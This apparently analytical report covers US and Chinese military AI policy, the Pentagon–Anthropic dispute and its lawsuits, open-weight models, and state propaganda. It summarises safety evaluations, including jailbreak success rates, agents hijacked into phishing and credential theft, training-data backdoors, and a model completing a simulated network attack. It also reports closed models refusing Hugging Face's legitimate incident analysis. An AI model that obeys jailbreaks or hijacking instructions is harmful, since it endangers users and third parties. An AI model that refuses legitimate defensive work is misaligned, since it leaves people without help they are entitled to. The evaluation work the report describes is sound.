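On 9 January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent his senior staff an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

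That last line is an opinion, and the only order attached to it is for officials to measure how quickly projects put AI into use. Orders elsewhere in the strategy affect safeguards more directly.

| Subject | What Hegseth says | What he orders |
|---|---|---|
| New models | The forces can't work with models that are months or years old | A schedule with suppliers that allows deployment within 30 days of public release, as a main criterion for choosing what to buy |
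| Obstacles | Staff should weigh risks as if the country were at war | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute |
| Usage rules | Models must be free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications | "Any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services within 180 days |
| Access | Staff should have the leading models "directly in the hands" | GenAI.mil, a platform for three million civilian and military personnel |

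Hegseth doesn't explain what he means by "imperfect alignment". If he means what AI researchers mean, he is accepting that some tools will do things their operators didn't intend, which endangers American troops first.

The 30-day target puts the most pressure on testing. Each new Claude model is a complete replacement for the old one rather than an update, so the Pentagon and its cloud providers have to evaluate it before they approve it for operations. Thirty days may be enough to test a model that summarizes documents, but it is very little time to test one that helps plan strikes, unless the developer hands the model over before the public release.

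Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the things that can block progress, alongside contracting and hiring. No test is waived unless the board decides to waive it, and the board could focus on slow paperwork instead. But the strategy also rewards haste, because future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. A manager who held a tool back for another month of testing would have less use and mission benefit to report.

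### What the board can't waive

The board has no power over Acts of Congress, and "any lawful use" still excludes uses that violate the laws of war, the Constitution's limits on searches or the surveillance statutes. Congress also requires realistic operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production, although a chatbot that the Pentagon rents as a service would not normally count as such a programme.

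The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a 2023 Pentagon directive, number 3000.09, which is weaker than a statute. It requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and that the weapons pass rigorous testing. Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention the directive, but he tells officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. As the strategy is worded, the board could waive parts of any directive that only repeats the department's own policy.

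Hegseth classes GenAI.mil as office work, though its size makes it sound alarming. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models GenAI.mil offers. A separate project, Agent Network, covers AI for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a missing safeguard would matter far more.

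### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic's usage rules a security risk. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this largely undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

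In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", months before the January strategy made this demand general policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would attack without a human decision.

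Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged emails and draft contracts with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December to March. Relations worsened after an operation that media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's part in it, and Michael took this as the company questioning a military operation. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

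Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

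At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different procurement laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

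### Who should decide what a military model may do

The Pentagon's basic argument is that elected leaders and the law determine what the armed forces may do, and that a company takes away part of that authority when it adds its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

There is also a practical argument against depending on a supplier, since an officer in the middle of an operation can't stop to negotiate with one. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the two bans. If that was the offer, it was a bad one for a force that might be under attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations apart from the usage rules, but if the Pentagon had to call for an exception, it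 would still need a kind of approval from the company.

A model trained to refuse some tasks might also refuse a legitimate one at the worst moment, because nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Claude did refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

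Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the argument in more measured terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of something the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael later extended this argument to contractors. Most of the companies that supply the Pentagon build weapons, so he sees a tool they can't use for weapons as a weakness in the supply chain.

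Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said Anthropic's limits came from knowing how its models fail, not from second-guessing the military. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was never written to address. A government could assemble a detailed picture of millions of people without breaking any particular rule, so requiring uses to be lawful is a weak limit.

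Anthropic also denies that it had a veto. Its usage rules for the Pentagon were only contract terms. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

This last point seems to me decisive against the ban, though not against the Pentagon's original demand. — 

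A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse to sign and buy from someone else, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so. Dependence on one supplier is a good reason to switch, but it hardly justifies stopping a maker of boots or aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing over who decides how the Pentagon may use Claude, not over a planned operation.

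### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under each procurement law go to a different court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives most of the dates for the Washington case.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Lin temporarily blocked one designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refused to suspend the other |
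| 27 August | California | Lin ruled the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the second, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing |
| 18 November | D.C. Circuit | The government opposed it |

In April the Washington judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran, and the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its operations there.

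By August the government had dropped its most serious claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the government's remaining argument was that officials no longer trusted the company, partly because it had criticised them in the press. She ruled that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

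The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result partly because the statute before it is broader. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something, even with "noble intentions". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, as Mondaq notes.

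This reasoning could apply to every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. A supplier that wants to avoid the same label therefore has a reason to sell the Pentagon a version that refuses as little as possible. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

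In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports the government's reply that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to agree because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

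Michael hadn't softened his position by then. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview on 20 November in which he said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState says the company had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for weapons development, and Lin found that it had agreed to drop all but two restrictions. Michael may have been referring to Anthropic's standard terms.

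### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI says it accepted use for all lawful purposes in its Pentagon deal but kept its technical controls. It also says it shares Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract ties the limits on both largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Those limits were probably easier for Hegseth to accept because they add little to the rules his department already had to follow.

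In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost the contract to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral. But some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, though they had no commercial reason to do so.

Less is public about xAI. The Pentagon offers Grok on GenAI.mil, and Hegseth's strategy requires "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract, so xAI has presumably accepted them. Hegseth's remark to Amodei that no other supplier had raised such concerns also suggests that it has. The remark doesn't show whether xAI runs filters on the military version or lets the Pentagon switch them off.

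The Pentagon has made it policy to abandon one layer of safeguards, the supplier's usage rules. It has also put testing under pressure. It has not issued a general order for developers to remove refusal training, although Hegseth wants no "ideological tuning" and the D.C. Circuit now treats trained refusals as a supply risk.

### China's military and DeepSeek

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their models, so neither company can hold the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to usage rules. A Chinese commander who wants a language model can use one of theirs without negotiating such rules.

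The best public evidence comes from procurement notices. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools built on DeepSeek's models, all from a six-month period. Private companies won most of the contracts. The PLA's purchasing site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these tools are a tiny share of what it buys.

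CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek as well as DeepSeek. The Chinese company DataExa launched a military version of an autonomous AI agent in March 2026, according to the newsletter China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, which relies partly on the company's own material.

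A procurement notice shows what an army wants to buy, not whether the product arrived or works. Reuters couldn't verify all the notices Jamestown had seen, and neither DeepSeek nor the defence ministry answered its questions (Taipei Times, 2025). Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* also points out that Chinese sources often write "large model", which can mean something other than generative AI.

The performance claims deserve even more caution. The Decoder reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the analysis.

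Some Chinese military researchers have wanted more safeguards, at least on paper, because an unreliable tool would hurt the PLA itself. Cheung and Lau cite experts who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Language models have also tended to be too aggressive in simulated crises. Other experts worried about leaks, enemy manipulation of open models and the loss of human oversight. They recommended extra verification and access controls.

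Cheung and Lau don't describe a Chinese order like Hegseth's, but the PLA might keep such an order secret. The available evidence shows that the PLA is adopting weakly guarded tools because they are cheap, Chinese and free of foreign control. It can't show whether Chinese officers have removed any safeguards, or whether they test their tools more or less carefully than Americans do.

There is little evidence on whether Russia's armed forces have dropped safeguards. Defense One ran a headline in September 2026 accusing Russia of using American-built AI for attack drones, cyberattacks and fake news. If that is right, Russia is another state that can get useful models without building them. But drones often rely on image recognition rather than language models, and the accusation doesn't establish what rules Russian forces follow when they use either.

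### How much of this was rivalry

The Pentagon's stated reason for haste is rivalry. Hegseth calls military AI an "arms race" and ties the 30-day target and the attack on "blockers" to staying ahead. He doesn't name China in the strategy, and an official who wants to cut paperwork can cite rivalry even if it isn't the motive. Still, his orders fit the reason he gives, and it was probably a real one.

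The case that rivalry drove the changes is weaker for usage rules. Hegseth put the "any lawful use" order in a passage that also attacks diversity programmes and "utopian idealism". When he and Trump denounced Anthropic in February, they complained about a "woke" company and unelected executives and mentioned no rival state. Two explanations for the officials' actions do not depend on rivalry with China. Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit thought they were reacting to a refused contract term.

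The ban also made the Pentagon slower. Hegseth had told his staff that they must have the latest and best models, then barred one he had praised. A government that cared only about keeping pace with China would have kept Claude and argued about the two clauses later, though it might accept a short-term loss to stop future suppliers from imposing limits. That motive is very different from needing autonomous weapons because China has them.

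Anthropic's supporters appeal to the same rivalry. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials told the D.C. Circuit that the company's position strengthens America's global edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Without a Chinese competitor, the Pentagon would probably have fielded these tools more slowly and tested them for longer, but it would very likely still have objected to Anthropic's two clauses.

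## Do governments back open-weight models despite weak safeguards?

The American and Chinese governments both encourage companies to publish model weights, although officials in both countries have also warned about misuse. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone, including the Chinese military, can build on its models without negotiating usage rules.

### What a country that is behind can gain

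A country whose best models come second will struggle to charge the leader's prices, but it can win users by giving its models away. It also gives up less by releasing them than the leader would, because its rival already has better models.

Chinese companies have won many users this way. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper arguing that American companies should publish more weights. Developers on Hugging Face have made more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese companies also attach fewer conditions. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese ones have one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

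Free models don't always become popular. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A month after its release, it had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same point, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

Open weights also push down a rival's prices. Any company with servers can sell access to the model, so competition brings the price close to the cost of computing. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the best-value American model in its comparison, on five of seven tests. This advantage may be recent, since in September 2025 CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

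A country can also gain influence in standards negotiations between governments when foreign developers rely on its models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the shortage of cheap, open American models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which launched in July 2026 with 29 member countries, according to Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*.

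The drawback of open release is lost revenue. Schaefer notes that as training becomes more expensive, Chinese companies will be more tempted to keep their models closed and charge for them.

### Xi's speech and the American plan

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a much larger model whose weights it planned to publish within days. In the official translation, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In his next point, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. He didn't say which aim should take priority if publishing a model made misuse easier.

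Some observers took the line about open source as proof that China would keep publishing open-weight models whatever the risks. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that they ignored the second point. Chinese policy has long paired development with security, and the country's rules on generative AI give the two equal emphasis. Webster thinks Beijing knows the two can conflict and hasn't decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

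The US federal government had endorsed open models a year earlier. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) states that they could become global standards in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". It calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and promises a "supportive environment" for them, including easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It lets developers decide whether to publish, and its passage on open models does not require them to pass a safety test first. The administration took this approach even though some of its members worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

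The plan links open models to national influence more directly than Xi did. But it also gives reasons unrelated to China. For example, many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they can't send to the supplier of a closed model.

Washington treats its most capable closed models very differently. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. CFG had expected roughly this division by capability.

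### Beijing prepares to limit what leaves the country

Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own before Xi spoke. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that crosses any one of three thresholds:

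| Threshold | Chinese models that cross it |
|---|---|
| Training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations | None by 20 October 2026; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

A ministry spokesperson said that non-state groups could use such technology to attack infrastructure or government systems, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This safety argument concerns misuse that open weights make hard to stop, but the draft addresses it only indirectly. The controls could apply to a model because it is among the world's safest, while leaving out a small model with weak safeguards.

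The draft also exempts anything already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. Even after that, open-source exports would get automatic licences, so companies would mostly just have to register them. Companies could also keep selling access to a controlled model through a website or app, because the ministry doesn't count that as exporting the technology.

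Registration began immediately, although the draft was open for public comment until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered models for open release by 22 October. The registration form covers the recipient, the end use and how secret the technology is, so officials would learn little from it about whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

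Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so. Rivalry could therefore reduce the number of Chinese open-weight models if officials decide that the best ones are too valuable to share.

### How well DeepSeek's safeguards work

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

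CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI therefore didn't measure any filters DeepSeek might add to that service. This was the right choice for judging an open-weight release, because people who download the model don't get those filters either.

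CAISI has an interest in the results of its evaluation. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the Action Plan ordered it to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

But researchers outside government found much the same weakness. In January 2025, a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none of them, Fortune (2025) reported. Other leading models showed at least partial resistance.

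The research organisation FAR.AI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. The model refused every direct request, but attackers with little skill got past its refusals 98% to 100% of the time, according to *Security Stress Test*. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. DeepSeek had evidently trained the model to refuse, so it must have seen some value in refusals. Leaving a published jailbreak unfixed looks more like carelessness than a deliberate decision to accept the risk.

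### GLM-5.2 did better

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's abilities, political censorship and downloads, but it included almost nothing about safeguards and reported no jailbreak or hijacking results.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

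To test for misuse, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2's safeguards did much worse when requests stated no harmful purpose. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test in which a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and must build an attack that exploits the flaw. GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 turns per task. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

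The American models had their filters on for these safeguard tests, as they would for the public, while GLM-5.2 relied only on its training. A user who runs GLM-5.2 at home gets no filters, so the comparison reflects what users of each model would encounter. But it can't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than American companies do, because some of the American refusals may have come from the filters.

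CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound. It tested only what people could get from a model by prompting it, but anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals altogether.

### Kimi K3

CAISI tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, UK AISI. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

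The first test was ExploitBench, using all 41 of its software flaws. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Some figures for the other models come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
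| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker likes (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once somebody gives it a way in and tells it to attack. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

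Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran with their filters off because the testers wanted to know the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the filters on, so they could probably complete far fewer than 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 may well be more useful to a criminal with no special access, even though it is the less capable attacker. UK AISI and CAISI didn't measure how far the American models get with their filters on, which would have settled the question.

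The assessment is also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They didn't report on biology or agent hijacking. Still, one completed attack shows that the model can carry one out, and British involvement makes the result harder to dismiss as American marketing.

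### American and European open models

Users can remove the safeguards from American and European open-weight models too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models.

Developers differ in how much safety work they do before releasing a model. The Manhattan Institute points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 tests. OpenAI also reported more about its safety testing than Meta did for Llama 4. CAISI compared the Chinese models only with American ones, so it's unclear how Mistral's would have done.

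Good training matters more for hijacking than for misuse. A criminal will remove a model's refusals, but a business has no reason to remove the training that protects its own agent from a malicious email. The 12-fold difference in hijacking is therefore a real danger to DeepSeek's users. The difference in misuse, 94% versus 8%, matters mainly for people who don't know how to alter a model or where to download an altered one.

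The Manhattan Institute suggests that models like DeepSeek's are easy to jailbreak because of a deliberate choice of "model design and public policy on the part of China". The gpt-oss result shows that DeepSeek could have done better. But the public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, which comes from Z.ai, a company under the same government. This is evidence against a Chinese policy of weak safeguards, since such a policy would probably have applied to Z.ai too.

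### The case that openness makes people safer

Supporters of open weights say that outsiders can inspect the models. A researcher with the weights can study a model's inner workings, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later, while a closed service doesn't guarantee any of these. The Action Plan also makes this argument.

Inspection can miss hidden behaviour in a model. Researchers at Anthropic and UK AISI found that 250 planted documents in the training data can be enough to create a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only when somebody uses the right trigger. The Manhattan Institute thinks checking a model for backdoors may be impossible, though nobody has publicly shown that a state put one in a Chinese model. Testers can still find cruder problems. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws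 when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs.

The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers.

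CAISI's evaluation counted it as a fault that GLM-5.2 would work on exploits, but Hugging Face needed a model that would do similar work. A developer of closed models could meet that need by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses fewer requests. However, arranging access takes time, and a small company under attack may not already have been approved.

Open weights also spread power more widely. Because of Washington's order in June, Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to two models they had been using. Nobody can cut off a company's access to a model it has downloaded. Semafor reports a related argument about privacy from the China specialist Samm Sacks, who says an American firm worried about its data going to China should care about who runs the server, not who made the model.

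None of these benefits requires a developer to publish its most dangerous model as soon as it is ready. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies publish capable open models on a regular schedule, but only after independent evaluators have judged the risk. In return, the companies would get antitrust protection so they could work together on security. The proposal is meant to help the United States beat China, so people can want to win the competition over open models and still support safety tests before release.

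### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build Kimi K3 and of switching accounts and access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

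Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, which could be true even if the company also used Fable's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects the later stage of training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). A model's basic abilities come from an earlier stage that needs enormous computing power.

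The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any Chinese model improved, and the companies making the accusations are losing customers to those models. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that a person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that American defences against distillation had helped delay the company's next large model, GLM-5.5. If the source is right, distillation was useful to Z.ai.

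The dispute matters for safeguards because distillation can copy a closed model's abilities, but not its filters or account monitoring, into a model that anyone can modify. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may also have limited what Moonshot could copy. They block advanced requests about hacking, so few answers would have been available to train on, which could explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at general tasks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and CAISI had already found in 2025, before Fable came out, that DeepSeek trailed the American models most in software and cyber tasks.

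Distillation also discourages American companies from publishing weights. The Manhattan Institute says they keep even their older models closed partly because they fear competitors would copy them.

The United States has responded by making it harder for Chinese companies to build large models. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts their use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects its releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses that computing power entirely. That would give defenders more time between models, but the rule gives Moonshot no reason to add safeguards to the next one. A company that has fallen behind schedule might even be tempted to test less.

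### State strategy or company choice

There is no public sign that the American or Chinese government ordered a company to publish a model. The American plan expressly leaves the decision to developers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all publish some models and keep others closed, which suggests that they decide model by model based on what suits their business. DigiChina thought Moonshot's launch on the eve of Xi's speech looked coordinated, but a company would want to launch a new model during China's biggest AI conference anyway.

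Both governments have mostly encouraged and permitted the release of open models, which they expect to bring them influence. Beijing could have stopped the releases but hasn't, and nobody knows whether the companies would have continued against its wishes. Rivalry probably made both governments more tolerant of the risk, but companies had commercial reasons to publish before either leader endorsed the practice.

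The quality of the safeguards looks even more like a company's own choice. DeepSeek and Z.ai work under the same laws and face the same foreign rival, yet their models differed greatly in how well they resisted hijacking. Neither government appears to have asked for weaker safeguards, but both are responsible for apparently not requiring models to resist jailbreaks before publication.

China's government has been more directly involved in model releases since October 2026. Companies now have to register a new model covered by the draft controls before publishing it, so officials know about the release in advance. If such a model helps someone attack a hospital or a power grid, Beijing will find it harder to say that the company alone decided to release it.

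## What state-linked groups have done with generative AI

Governments often leave hacking and propaganda to state-linked groups, mainly so they can deny involvement, though these groups can also work faster. US prosecutors said in 2025 that I-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, hacked some targets on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to at least 43 Chinese security bureaus. It charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. A government that buys data this way doesn't have to plan or authorise the attack.

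Contractors can also help a government get around its own rules. Mali's security services need a court order to see some phone records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant, probably working with the country's intelligence service, who designed a phone surveillance system to avoid that requirement.

However, a government has less control over outsiders, and they leak. I-Soon's internal documents, for example, appeared online in 2024. But generative AI is increasing the number of companies a government can hire. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that the technology has cut costs enough for "a lot more firms" to offer influence campaigns.

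### A Russian-linked site before and after it adopted AI

Some of the best evidence on what propagandists have gained from AI so far comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The site made up journalists and helped spread more than a dozen false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated its claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

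In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after 20 September 2023, when it began using a language model. Until then, its operators had copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. Afterwards, they had the model rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a particular slant. They left the model's notes in some published articles, including a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3 and another stating that the text favoured Republicans and Donald Trump.

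The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the earlier, busier period as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The range of topics also grew. The researchers' measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though it averages the mix of topics within each article, so it only indirectly reflects how much the whole site covered. The site also published more about guns and crime, an increase that remained when the researchers controlled for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

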